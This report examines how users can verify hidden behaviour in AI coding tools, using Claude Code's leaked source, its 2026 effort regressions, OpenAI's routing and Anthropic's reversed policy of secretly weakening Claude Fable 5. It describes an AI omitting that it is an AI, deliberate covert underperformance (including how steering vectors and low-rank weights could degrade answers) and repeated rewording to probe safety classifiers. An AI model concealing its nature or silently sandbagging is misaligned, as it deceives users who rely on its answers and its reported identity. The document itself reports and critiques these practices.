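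Whether a feature is active for user u at time t therefore depends on several conditions at once:

active(u, t) = included in the build AND remote flag on for u at t AND account and connection qualify

Reading the source code can reveal a hidden control, but not whether it takes effect for a given user. Kim (2026) describes a feature in Claude Code that could ask Anthropic's server to add decoy tool descriptions to the system prompt, to spoil the data of anyone recording the traffic to train a rival model. The feature required a build-time switch, a session started from the command line, a direct connection to Anthropic and a remote flag. Readers of the source could confirm these four conditions, but they couldn't tell which users met them. They also couldn't check whether the server acted on the request, because its code had not leaked.

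Leaving out one condition can make an accurate finding false. Claude Code's "undercover mode" tells the model to omit internal codenames and any mention that it is an AI when it contributes to public projects. *Claude Code's Entire Source Code Got Leaked via a Sourcemap in npm* (Kuberwastaken, 2026) notes that the mode was for Anthropic employees and that public builds leave it out. *Inside Claude Code* doesn't mention this restriction, so readers could easily conclude that every customer's copy hides its involvement.

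Scientific American reported that Claude Code appeared to scan public users' messages for insults and phrases such as "this sucks". According to Aras, a match marks the message as negative in Anthropic's usage data but doesn't change Claude's behaviour. A member of the Claude Code team confirmed the feature on X.

*Effort, Fast Mode, and Thinking* explains that, in the leaked code, Opus 4.6 defaulted to medium reasoning effort for Pro subscribers. For Max and Team subscribers, it did so only if a remote configuration called `tengu_grey_step2` was enabled. Someone reading the code could learn that Anthropic was able to lower the default for these subscribers remotely, but not whether it had done so.

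Staff could also set effort as a number, which the public build did not allow. Claude Code labelled values up to 50 as low, up to 85 as medium, up to 100 as high, and anything above that as `max`. In a comment beside the default, an engineer warned colleagues not to change it without telling the people responsible for the model launch and research, because changing it can greatly affect quality.

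Reading source code does not always reveal what a hidden feature does. Three people who read the leaked source described KAIROS, one of its best-known hidden features, differently. Kim described it as an unreleased autonomous agent, Aras described it as an internal mode of the desktop app, and *How Anthropic Hides Features in Plain Sight* lists it as a way to run agents on a schedule. These descriptions may cover parts of the same system. Flag names such as `tengu_marble_anvil` don't indicate what the flags do, so readers had to infer it from the surrounding code.

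### Why the counts of flags differ

Published counts of Claude Code's hidden flags range from "dozens" to 784. Many articles repeated the figure of 44, which appears in Expert Insights' *Anthropic Accidentally Leaks Claude Code Source In npm Release Mistake*. These numbers measure different things:

| Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Dozens | Flags for features that seemed finished but had not shipped | Axios |
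| 44 | Flags tied to unreleased capabilities | Expert Insights |
| 89 | Distinct build-time feature switches | *How Anthropic Hides Features in Plain Sight* |
| More than 291 | Places where the code checks for a staff build | *How Anthropic Hides Features in Plain Sight* |
| More than 500 | Names described as remote flags | *How Anthropic Hides Features in Plain Sight* |
| 784 | Distinct names beginning with `tengu_` in version 2.1.81 | *How Claude Code actually works* |

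The figure of 291 counts one switch many times, because every check reads the same `USER_TYPE` value. The figure of 784 is too high because Claude Code uses the prefix `tengu_` both for remote flags and for events in its usage data, such as the start of a session, and a search for the prefix finds both. *How Claude Code actually works* acknowledges that most of its 784 names are events. The figure of more than 500 may also include some events.

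Adding the counts together would be meaningless, and none of them is the number of hidden features active for a typical user. A flag may be off for everyone, or Anthropic may use it only in an emergency, to turn off a faulty feature.

### Logs and network records

Records of a user's own requests can provide evidence about a particular session, which source code cannot. An organisation can send Claude Code's traffic through a gateway, its own server that forwards requests to the provider. Anthropic documents which requests such a gateway receives. The records can include the model name and effort level that Claude Code requested.

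Responses also contain evidence. Anthropic's `thinking_tokens` field gives the number of output tokens a model used for reasoning, even if the reasoning is hidden. Codex users discovered from similar records that OpenAI had rerouted their requests to another model, and Stella Laurenzo used Claude Code's session logs to check whether its work had declined.

*How Claude Code actually works* combined code analysis with recorded traffic. The code showed that Claude Code adds a label called `redact-thinking` to a request if the user is connected directly to Anthropic, has not asked for thinking summaries, and has a certain remote flag switched on. If the label appears in a user's traffic, all three conditions were probably true for that request, which the code alone could not have shown.

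People can see from a record that a setting was on and still misunderstand what it did. Some users saw the `redact-thinking` label and suspected that Anthropic was cutting Claude's reasoning. Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on the forum Hacker News as bcherny that the setting only hid the thinking from the interface. The label fits his explanation, but it wasn't enough for users to confirm it.

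Records also don't fully capture what happens on the provider's servers. A recorded request shows what left the user's machine, but the server can still change it. The response contains only what the provider chooses to report, and it can be unintentionally misleading, as OpenAI's effort field is after a mid-conversation update.

### Example: a suspected cut in effort

Suppose a developer has set Claude Code to high effort. For the past week its answers have seemed careless, and the developer suspects that Anthropic has secretly lowered the effort for some subscribers. Each method could produce a result that seems to confirm this:

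| Method | Possible result | What it would establish | Innocent explanations left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask Claude | It answers "medium" | Almost nothing | Claude guessed |
| Repeat last month's test prompts many times | Claude uses 40% fewer reasoning tokens | Claude's behaviour changed | A newer model under the same name, different project instructions, an update to Claude Code |
| Read a recovered prompt | It contains a medium effort value | Prompts probably carry an effort value | The prompt came from someone who had chosen medium |
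| Read Claude Code's source | A remote flag can lower the default | Anthropic is able to lower it | The flag was off, or didn't matter because the developer had chosen a level |
| Record the requests | They ask for medium effort | Claude Code requested medium in this session | A forgotten environment variable, a colleague's shared settings, an administrator's cap |

Only the recorded request proves that the developer wasn't getting the chosen effort level, but it doesn't show who changed it. Administrators have been able to cap effort since September 2026, according to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.267 Major Updates* (2026). The developer could check for local causes by running the same version on another computer with clean settings and a personal account. If those requests specify high effort, the cause was probably in the original machine's settings or the organisation's. If they still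 specify medium, a remote flag becomes more likely, and the developer can look for it in the code.

The records might instead show that every request specified high effort. That would rule out a lower setting in Claude Code, but the developer could still be right that Claude was reasoning less. Cherny, writing as bcherny, described such a case after reading five transcripts from a dissatisfied user. Anthropic's telemetry showed high effort on every request, yet Claude had produced no reasoning on the turns where it made up facts, such as an API's version number. On turns with deep reasoning, its answers were correct. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking had allotted too little reasoning to some turns.

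As Anthropic documents, Claude decides on each request whether to think, so one turn without reasoning is weak evidence of a hidden setting. If Claude skips reasoning on 5% of turns for ordinary reasons, the chance of at least one such turn in a session of 40 is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

The developer would need to compare the share of skipped turns over many similar tasks before and after the suspected change. Even the provider can struggle with this. Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing complaints about Claude Code in early 2026 from normal variation, but later traced them to real changes.

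If the requests still ask for high effort but reasoning has dropped across hundreds of comparable turns, the most likely cause is a change on Anthropic's side. The server might be replacing the effort value, adding a new instruction or running an updated model. The developer's records would look the same in each case, and the developer couldn't use Claude Code's source to tell which it was, because the change happened after the request left the computer.

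## Predictability: Claude Code's effort settings in 2026

In early 2026, many Claude Code users suspected that Anthropic had made the model work less without telling them. Anthropic later traced part of the problem to specific changes with known dates, so the case is a good test of whether an effort setting is predictable. A setting is predictable if the same request under the same named setting gives the same distribution of results over time, and if the provider announces a change before users do more work that relies on the old behaviour.

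The first condition allows single answers to vary at random. If s is the setting as the user knows it, such as "high" or "default", and t is the date, then

pₜ(y | x, s) = Σ Pₜ(c | s) · p(y | x, c; θₜ), summed over c

Here c is any full configuration that the provider might attach to the name s on that date. The results can drift because the provider replaces the model θ or attaches the same name to a different configuration. Neither condition requires the results to be good, so a model whose results at low effort are equally poor every week is predictable.

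### Two changes and a bug

The first change came on February 9, according to Boris Cherny (writing as bcherny). When Opus 4.6 launched, Claude Code switched to adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to reason on each turn.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. According to Anthropic's April 23 postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Opus 4.6 at high effort sometimes thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much faster responses on most tasks. Users who had explicitly chosen high kept it. The first condition therefore still held for the "high" setting but not for the default.

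A third change, on March 26, went wrong and affected users at every effort level. When a session sits idle for more than an hour, the server drops the cached conversation and has to process all of it again at the next message. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) quotes Cherny's example of a 900,000-token session, where that one message would use up a large part of a subscriber's allowance. To reduce this usage, Anthropic had Claude Code discard old reasoning when a user came back to an idle session.

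Claude Code was supposed to discard Claude's earlier reasoning once. Because of a bug, it did so on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block. Suppose Claude decides that it must not rename a function because another program calls it. A few turns later, the conversation still contains Claude's edits but not the reason for leaving that function alone, so Claude may rename it. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude lost even the reasoning from the turn in progress. Repeatedly discarding reasoning also kept breaking the cache, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

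### Laurenzo's report

In early April, Stella Laurenzo, senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, wrote on GitHub that Claude Code had become much worse at complex engineering. According to TechRadar, she added that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* describes how readers connected the anonymous-looking account to her.

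Her complaint, unlike most, included measurements. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) presents the full analysis, based on the engineer's own Claude Code logs from January 30 to April 1. The logs cover 6,852 session files, 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 thinking blocks. Claude did the analysis and wrote the text.

| Measure | January 30 – February 12 | March 8 – 23 |
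|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 33.7% |
| Whole-file rewrites as a share of changes | 4.9% | 10.0% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 5.9 |

An agent that edits a file without reading it can easily break code elsewhere or duplicate existing code. Effort also controls how many files Claude reads, so lower effort can be expected to cause these problems.

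The reasoning was harder to measure because Claude Code stopped storing its text in early March. By March 12, every new thinking block in the logs had no text, though each still had a signature, the string that holds the encrypted reasoning. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes one such block with a signature about 600 characters long. Longer reasoning produces a longer signature. In 7,146 older blocks with both text and a signature, the correlation between the two lengths was 0.97, so benvanik's analysis used signature length to estimate the length of the missing text.

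By that estimate, the median block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and 560 in the first days of March. The readable text was probably already a summary, so these figures are better for comparing weeks than for judging how much Claude reasoned.

### How far the logs could show a cause

The analysis linked the decline to the hiding of the thinking text, but the signature estimates support Cherny's reply that only the interface had changed. The estimates were about 560 characters just before most of the text was hidden and about 600 afterwards, so nearly all of the decline had already happened.

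Comparing the logs with the dates of known changes narrows the possible causes further:

| Change | Date | What the logs show |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and adaptive thinking | February 9 | Estimated thinking was down 67% by late February; reads per edit went from 5.2 that week to 2.8 the next |
| Default lowered to medium | March 4 | No clear further fall in estimated thinking |
| Thinking text hidden | March 5–12 | No clear further fall in estimated thinking |
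| Bug that discarded reasoning | March 26 | Reads per edit went from 2.0 that week to 1.6 in the next, where the logs end |
| Limit on answer length | April 16 | Nothing, because the logs end on April 1 |

The lower default may not have applied to Laurenzo's team. According to *The Claude Code Nerf*, an essay written before the postmortem, she told Cherny the team had been running at maximum effort for some time and this had not helped.

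InfoQ writes that the symptoms in Laurenzo's report align closely with the three causes in Anthropic's postmortem. The symptoms are the kind those causes would produce, but most of the decline in these logs came before the earliest of the three. The February 9 change, which the postmortem omits, fits best.

Even that match is weak evidence of a cause. A new model and a new way of thinking arrived together, so their effects can't be separated using the logs. Reads per edit had also fallen before February 9, from 21.8 in the first week of the logs to 6.3 in the second, although the first week contains only a few days.

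The engineer's work also changed. In February, benvanik ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one project. By early March, benvanik was running five to ten or more across ten projects, with agents starting other agents. The percentages in the analysis imply about 1,200 edits in the good period and about 15,000 in the bad one. A few weeks of focused work on familiar code may simply have involved more reading per edit.

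Some of the other figures are questionable. The analysis counts 5,608 user prompts in February but only 1,498 requests to the model, although nearly every prompt needs at least one request. The February logs are therefore probably incomplete, which makes the reported 80-fold rise in requests the next month unreliable. A script that caught Claude trying to stop early fired 173 times after March 8 and never before, but its author wrote it in response to those incidents, so the lack of earlier detections is little evidence that the behavior was new.

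The analysis also suggests that Anthropic had begun rationing thinking according to load, because the estimates varied more by hour of the day after the text disappeared. The ratio between the highest and lowest hourly medians rose from 2.6 to 8.8. Without two early-morning hours that had 13 and 50 samples, the later ratio is also about 2.6.

The logs are good evidence that Claude behaved differently for this engineer in March than in early February. To find the cause, someone would have had to run the same tasks with one setting changed at a time, but by then users could no longer fully recreate the earlier product.

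Cherny soon conceded part of the complaint, after another user's transcripts showed turns at high effort with no reasoning. As a stopgap, he recommended setting `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_ADAPTIVE_THINKING`, which makes Claude Code use a fixed thinking budget. In the replies, one user said the variable made a huge difference, while another set it and immediately got more poor results. Others objected that Anthropic had already closed Laurenzo's issue. One commenter defended Anthropic, pointing out that the second explanation came five hours after the first and relied on new transcripts.

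### The postmortem

Anthropic restored the high default on April 7 and fixed the reasoning bug on April 10. On April 16, it introduced another problem by adding a line to Claude Code's system prompt to curb Opus 4.7's tendency to write at length. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more.

Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. During its investigation, Anthropic ran a wider set of evaluations, removing lines of the prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the line on April 20. This was one of several evaluations, so the average loss across all coding work may have been smaller.

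| Change | In force | Who it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Medium default | March 4 – April 7 | Users of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 who had not chosen a level |
| Discarded reasoning | March 26 – April 10 | Sessions on the same models after an hour idle |
| Length limit | April 16 – 20 | Users of Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 |

Anthropic says the changes together looked like a broad and inconsistent decline because they reached different users at different times. Users could check their own logs against the dates. None of the three changes was in force from April 11 to 15, so if someone's results were as poor on those days as in late March, the postmortem does not explain that person's problem.

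The reasoning bug got past human and automated code review and several kinds of tests. It appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One changed how Claude Code displayed thinking, which also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so even engineers who tested the public version missed it. After learning of the bug, Anthropic ran its review tool on the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the error when given enough of the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

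Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the same build as customers, to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model, and to give any change that might make Claude less capable a longer trial and a gradual rollout. It also reset every subscriber's usage limits and opened an account on X, @ClaudeDevs, to explain product decisions.

Most of these remedies should help Anthropic notice a decline sooner. But gradual rollouts make Claude Code less predictable, because the same effort level can produce different behavior for different customers until the rollout ends. Anthropic also did not promise to announce each change to the system prompt. One commenter quoted by InfoQ had asked for such announcements, since Anthropic publishes benchmark results that depend on the prompt in use at the time.

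Some users doubted that the length limit had been removed. InfoQ reports that one user found similar instructions in the prompt after the announced removal, wrote a script to counteract them, and saw better output. InfoQ takes this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the evidence is one person's impression, and the script targeted several habits at once.

### Was the March change silent?

The critics also accused Anthropic of hiding the change to the default. *The Claude Code Nerf* says Anthropic gave users no advance notice and that none of the changes in Laurenzo's case appeared in release notes. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) says the company silently degraded its product for seven weeks.

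Anthropic says it explained the new default in a dialog inside Claude Code. Cherny adds that users could opt out in that dialog, and that Claude Code displayed the effort level the first few times they opened it. When people still complained, the company added startup notices and a more visible effort selector. When Axios asked about the complaints for *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), Anthropic pointed to a post on X from March 6, two days after the change, in which Cherny told users how to adjust the level.

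Both accounts can be true. People who open the program and read what it displays will see a dialog, but nobody sees it when a script starts Claude Code overnight. Someone who clicks past it can't look it up later unless the release notes mention it. One user told Cherny that they learned of the new default only after output quality collapsed, and that repairing the damage took about a day.

The change to the default barely met the second condition for people who read the dialog, because the notice arrived at the same time as the change. It didn't meet the condition for anyone else. Anthropic reports that most users stayed on medium, but this doesn't show how many knew about the change, because people who were happy with medium and people who never noticed it had changed would both have left the setting alone.

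In the same week that Claude Code lowered the default effort level, it also began hiding the thinking text, which removed the most obvious sign that Claude was reasoning less. Cherny gave the plausible explanation that most people don't look at the text and that leaving out the summaries saves time, but to users who were already suspicious, hiding the text looked like concealment.

Anthropic was slow to give a full explanation. Fortune (2026) reported on April 14 that the company had declined to answer specific questions about the complaints on the record. Rajesh Jethwa, a technology executive quoted by LeadDev, noted that the postmortem came about seven weeks after the first problem. LeadDev's word "silently" is too strong for the change to the default, given the dialog and Cherny's public replies. It is fairer for the reasoning bug, which affected users for two weeks and which Anthropic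 explained almost two weeks after fixing it. Anthropic could not have announced the bug in advance, but it could have told users it was investigating reports, which it says it began doing in early March.

The motive remains in dispute. *The Claude Code Nerf* argues that heavy users cost far more than they pay, so companies with fixed-price subscriptions will keep lowering quality where customers can't see it. Its main evidence is benvanik's estimate that one month's usage would have cost $42,121 at on-demand prices, compared with $400 in subscription fees. The essay gives the ratio as 122, but it is about 105; 122 is benvanik's figure for the rise in cost since February.

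Anthropic told Axios that the changes had nothing to do with limited computing capacity. But its postmortem lists making users' allowances last longer among the benefits of medium effort, so saving tokens was part of the decision. The essay also predicted that hidden quality would move in only one direction, but within weeks Anthropic had restored the high default and set Opus 4.7's default one level higher.

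### Effort labels that change meaning

A user who chooses an effort level and never touches it again can still see a change, because Anthropic sets the scale separately for each model. Opus 4.7 starts at `xhigh` in Claude Code, while Opus 4.8 starts at `high`. In its announcement of Opus 4.8, Anthropic says that on coding tasks the new default uses about as many tokens as the old one. If T is the typical number of tokens, then

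T(Opus 4.8, high) ≈ T(Opus 4.7, xhigh)

Users who had never set an effort level would therefore see little change in cost after upgrading, even though the default dropped from `xhigh` to `high`. Those who had chosen `high` for Opus 4.7 would probably pay more for the same setting.

AI Productivity's *Opus 4.8's "Low" Effort Now Outscores the Old "Max" on Coding Benchmarks* reports, citing the model's system card, that Opus 4.8 at low effort beats earlier Claude models at `max` on SWE-Bench Pro. This second-hand claim needs caution because the article also describes a new level above `max`, whereas Anthropic's extra level is between `high` and `max`. Even if the scores are right, they don't show that Anthropic changed what the effort levels mean, because a more capable model can score higher while doing the same amount of work. The token comparison is better evidence of such a change.

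Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* says that a request with no effort level now runs at medium, instead of high as in Opus 5. It also says that the new model tends to think more per turn at any given level, especially at `xhigh` and `max`. After the upgrade, a developer who had left effort unset may get less thinking, while one who had chosen `xhigh` gets more and may run into a token limit set for Opus 5. Anthropic advises developers to set the level explicitly and repeat their tests.

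This meets the second condition, since Anthropic documents the change and developers of API products choose when to change the model name. Claude Code users who leave the model on its default have less control, because a Claude Code update can move them to a new model. The meaning of a label can also change within a session. If a safety classifier flags a request and Claude Code falls back from Opus 5.5 to Opus 4.8, the session stays at medium, although Opus 4.8 normally starts at high.

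In August 2026, some users reported that Anthropic was running an experiment in which "high" behaved like the old "low". Anthropic has not confirmed this. If the reports are right, the experiment broke both conditions for the users in it, because the behaviour changed under the same label and nobody told them.

Anthropic tests some changes on small groups of users. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that one change for new subscribers was a test on about 2% of sign-ups. This makes an experiment with effort settings plausible, but it is not evidence that one took place.

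A new model could have produced the same impression. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic released Opus 5 on July 24 and promoted its effort control as a way for businesses to balance cost and capability. Claude Code then changed the default model from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 for several account types, including Max and Enterprise. A user who compared "high" in August with "high" in early July may have been comparing two models. To rule this out, users would need results from the same named model at the same effort level, ideally from accounts inside and outside the suspected experiment.

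### Frequent tuning or fixed settings

Anthropic has good reasons to keep adjusting effort. Models respond differently to the same amount of reasoning, so a level that suited one model may waste money or worsen results on the next. In its training material, Anthropic warns that with too much effort a model may find the right answer, keep checking, and then abandon it. Most users also keep the default, as they did in March, so a poor default affects far more people than a poor menu option.

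On April 7, Anthropic returned the default to high effort, as users had asked. A strict rule against changing the default would have prevented this and left them on medium.

The case for fixed settings is strongest for work that nobody watches. Someone typing to Claude Code can see a careless edit and correct it. One user quoted by InfoQ said that in an automated pipeline, a drop in quality goes unnoticed until several tasks later. Teams can rerun their tests after a settings change only if they know about it. Cherny himself describes avoiding changes to users' settings as one of Claude Code's product principles.

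Providers could satisfy both groups by giving configurations dated versions, as they already do for many models. New users would get the latest defaults, and a team with a tested pipeline could stay on the March version until it was ready to move. Providers would have to keep old versions running and would still need to force some updates, such as security fixes. Fixed versions would also preserve bugs, so a team that had pinned Claude Code's behaviour on March 27 would have kept losing Claude's reasoning after April 10.

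Developers can already get some predictability by calling the API directly with their own system prompt, a full model name and an explicit effort level. None of the three spring problems affected the API, so companies that did this avoided them all, but they had to build and maintain their own harness.

Claude Code users can fix the effort level and the model name, but an update can later change the name. According to Anthropic, one update replaced the exact name `claude-fable-5` in some users' personal settings with the alias `fable`, which points to newer models over time. The program displayed "(auto-updated)" once, at startup. The update did not replace the exact name in settings stored with a project or managed by an administrator.

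## Rerouted requests and secretly weakened answers

Even with an exact model name in every request, a developer can get an answer from a different model, or a deliberately worse answer from the right one. Three practices can cause this, and they look different to the user:

| Practice | Why the provider does it | Which model answers | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing for cost or difficulty | To save time and money on easy requests | Whichever one the router picks | One product name, with a shorter or longer wait |
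| Fallback for safety | A classifier has flagged the request as risky | A substitute, usually less capable | A notice if the provider shows one, otherwise an ordinary reply |
| Covert weakening | A classifier has flagged the request, and the provider doesn't want to reveal it | The chosen model, with its abilities reduced | An ordinary reply under the correct name |

Routing and fallback replace the weights θ with those of another model. The substitute has its own speed, style and tendencies, so a careful user may notice the change, and its name would appear in an accurate log. After covert weakening, an accurate log would still list the model the user chose, so the name would not reveal the change.

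### OpenAI's routers

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT's router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model for each message. This saved time and money because most questions don't need the slower model. But users had little evidence of which model had answered, apart from how long the reply took. Soon after the launch, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the router had broken for part of a day and that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result. Nobody had changed the models, but the router was presumably sending hard questions to the fast one.

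In September 2025, people who had chosen GPT-4o in ChatGPT noticed that a different model was answering some of their messages. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT at OpenAI, confirmed that the company was testing a system that switched models when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional subjects. OpenAI called this routing, but it is closer to a fallback because a judgement about risk triggers it. The substitute can be a reasoning model that OpenAI considers better suited to such conversations, so it isn't necessarily weaker.

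Turley said that OpenAI makes the switch one message at a time, and that ChatGPT will name the active model if the user asks. This helps only users who already suspect a switch and think to ask. The question is also a new message, which the router may send to a different model, so ChatGPT could correctly name the model answering the question when another model wrote the reply that made the user suspicious.

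OpenAI had a similar problem in February 2026, when it sent some requests for its coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, to the older GPT-5.2 because its systems had flagged them as possible cyber misuse. Some of the flags were wrong, and OpenAI did not yet notify users when it rerouted their requests. A developer whose requests were wrongly flagged would only have seen the agent perform worse, and might have blamed the new model or spent hours rewriting a sound prompt.

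### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The model has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which the company offered only to vetted partners, but it comes with classifiers that detect risky requests. When a request concerned cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user got a notice. In its launch post, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic said that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback to Opus 4.8.

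Anthropic treated requests about developing frontier language models differently. It disclosed limits on them on page 13 of the 319-page system card, giving as examples pretraining pipelines (the software for the first and largest stage of training), infrastructure for training across many machines, and the design of machine-learning chips. Anthropic has since replaced this passage, but Willison (2026) quotes the original. Anthropic wrote that it would limit Fable 5's effectiveness, rather than fall back to a different model, through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors or parameter-efficient fine-tuning. It also wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user".

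Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes a longer extract in which the company added that Claude would still respond helpfully and that it expected little other change in behaviour.

The estimate covers all traffic, and the effect on the organisations concerned could be much larger. Suppose that nearly all the affected requests come from 0.1% of organisations, and that these send k times as many requests as the average customer. The share of their requests that Anthropic would weaken is

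0.03% / (0.1% × k) = 30% / k

If the affected organisations sent an average number of requests, about 30% of their answers would be weaker. If they sent ten times the average, it would be 3%. Both are low estimates because they assume that 0.1% of organisations were affected, and Anthropic put the share below that.

The company gave two reasons for the limits. It worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this risk was. It also wanted to avoid helping those most willing to break its terms of service, which already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models.

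Several accounts get the original policy wrong. Anthropic's card listed distillation among the subjects with a visible fallback, but some outlets describe the hidden safeguard as a measure against distillation. Under the original policy, the user would have received a deliberately limited attempt from Fable 5, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, describes a silent switch to a less capable model, which would have given the user Opus 4.8's best attempt.

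### The reaction and the reversal

Protests began within hours of the release. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports criticism from open-source researchers and from AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly.

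Some critics objected mainly to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models who writes Interconnects, argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user is "categorically misaligned AI". He also asked why Anthropic had not simply used a visible classifier, as it had for biology. The word "misaligned" usually refers to a model's own goals, and here the company decided to weaken the answers, but the effect on a user who needs to rely on them is the same.

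Critics also feared that the restrictions would prevent academic researchers from measuring the model properly, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. A benchmark of AI research skills might have triggered the safeguard, and researchers would then have published the weakened score as Fable 5's real one.

Others objected to the restriction itself, whether or not users were told about it. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai argued that if Anthropic wanted to slow AI development, it should stop using its own best model for frontier research and let everyone else have access. He said that by restricting others instead, Anthropic would keep advancing the frontier and widen the gap in power. Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect, quoted in The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, took Anthropic to mean that it trusted nobody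 else to do AI research.

Anthropic reversed the policy late on June 10, the day after the release. It said flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 starting that week. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users would see more false positives while it improved the classifiers.

What users see now depends on how they reach the model. Anthropic (2026) says in the revised card that its web, desktop and mobile apps automatically switch to the latest Opus model and tell the user which model handled the request. Through the API, the server blocks the request and returns a reason with a category. Developers can then retry with another model or opt in to an automatic fallback, and the response records when the fallback is used. In some other Claude interfaces, developers can't turn off the automatic fallback, but the session produces an event each time it happens.

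Anthropic kept the restriction. A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this was partly for national security, because the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and Anthropic did not want Claude to help adversaries optimise their own. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the visibility but said that dropping this category of refusals entirely would be much better.

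### How a provider can weaken a model while it runs

In all three methods that Anthropic named, a classifier first flags the request. The methods then act at different points between the request and the reply. Anthropic did not publish details of its versions, so the examples below show how each method works in general.

The server can change the user's prompt from x to m(x) before the model reads it, for example by adding an instruction to keep the answer general or removing a detail the model needs. The user then gets an answer sampled from p(y | m(x), c; θ) when they expected one from p(y | x, c; θ).

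Adding a hidden instruction takes little work, and the provider can rewrite it in minutes. It is also the easiest method to expose, because the model can repeat the instruction in its answer or its reasoning. The added text also shows up in the bill if the provider charges for it, as with the 1,235 surplus tokens that Parikh found on Grok 4.7. The provider also depends on the model to follow the instruction without mentioning it, which conflicts with training the model to be honest.

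**Adding a steering vector.** The server leaves the text alone and changes the activations at some point in the computation:

h′ = h + αv

As before, h is the list of activations, v is the steering vector and α is its strength. Researchers could find a direction for weaker answers the same way as one for reasoning length, by comparing the model's average activations on expert and mediocre answers.

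The effect is easiest to calculate if the provider adds the vector just before the model scores the possible next tokens. Leaving out a normalisation step, the score of token i is uᵢ · h, where uᵢ is a list of numbers fixed in training, and the token's probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. Adding αv multiplies the odds of token i over token j by

exp(α(uᵢ − uⱼ) · v)

Suppose a program requires 100 correct choices and the model gets each one right 99% of the time. If the vector halves the odds of the right choice, the model is right about 98% of the time, a difference nobody would notice in a single line. But if the choices are independent, the chance of a program with no mistakes falls from 37% to 14%, so the user would see competent-looking code that fails more often.

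**Adding a small weight change.** In parameter-efficient fine-tuning, developers train a small number of extra weights and leave the original ones as they are. One common form, low-rank adaptation, replaces a large table of weights W with

W′ = W + BA

If W is an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix, it contains about 67 million numbers. B could be 8,192 × 16 and A 16 × 8,192, for a total of about 262,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Developers would train B and A on examples of the behaviour they want, such as plausible but shallow answers about training infrastructure.

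When an input z reaches this part of the model, the result is

W′z = Wz + B(Az)

The server can compute the second term separately and add it only for flagged requests, so one copy of the large model serves everyone. The second term also depends on the input, so the trained weights can leave ordinary sentences almost unchanged and alter the answer where the technical content matters, whereas a fixed steering vector pushes the activations in the same direction at every token. Trained weights are therefore more precise, but they require training data and must be retrained whenever the provider changes its aim.

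Weakening a model smoothly is difficult with any of these methods. In the revised card, Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in running copies of Mythos 5, along with what the company calls apparent distress. The launched version did not raise Anthropic's measures of distress above those of the unrestricted model. Anthropic does not attribute the failures to a particular method. The failures suggest a practical limit, because a heavy intervention visibly breaks the model's reasoning and would reveal a safeguard meant to be invisible.

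### Anthropic's argument for invisibility

Anthropic explained its original choice when it announced the reversal. thezvi reproduces the full statement, which rests on three premises:

1. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust.
2. Making a safeguard robust takes time.
3. An invisible safeguard can have a narrower target, so it produces very few false positives.

If these premises are true, a company that wants to release a model quickly and inconvenience few honest users has a reason to hide the safeguard. Anthropic now calls hiding it the wrong trade-off but still defends the premises. For instance, it warned that the visible version would be easier to work around.

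Probing is easy when a notice tells the attacker whether an attempt has worked. Suppose each rewording of a forbidden request has a 5% chance of getting past the classifier. After 50 rewordings, the chance that at least one has succeeded is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

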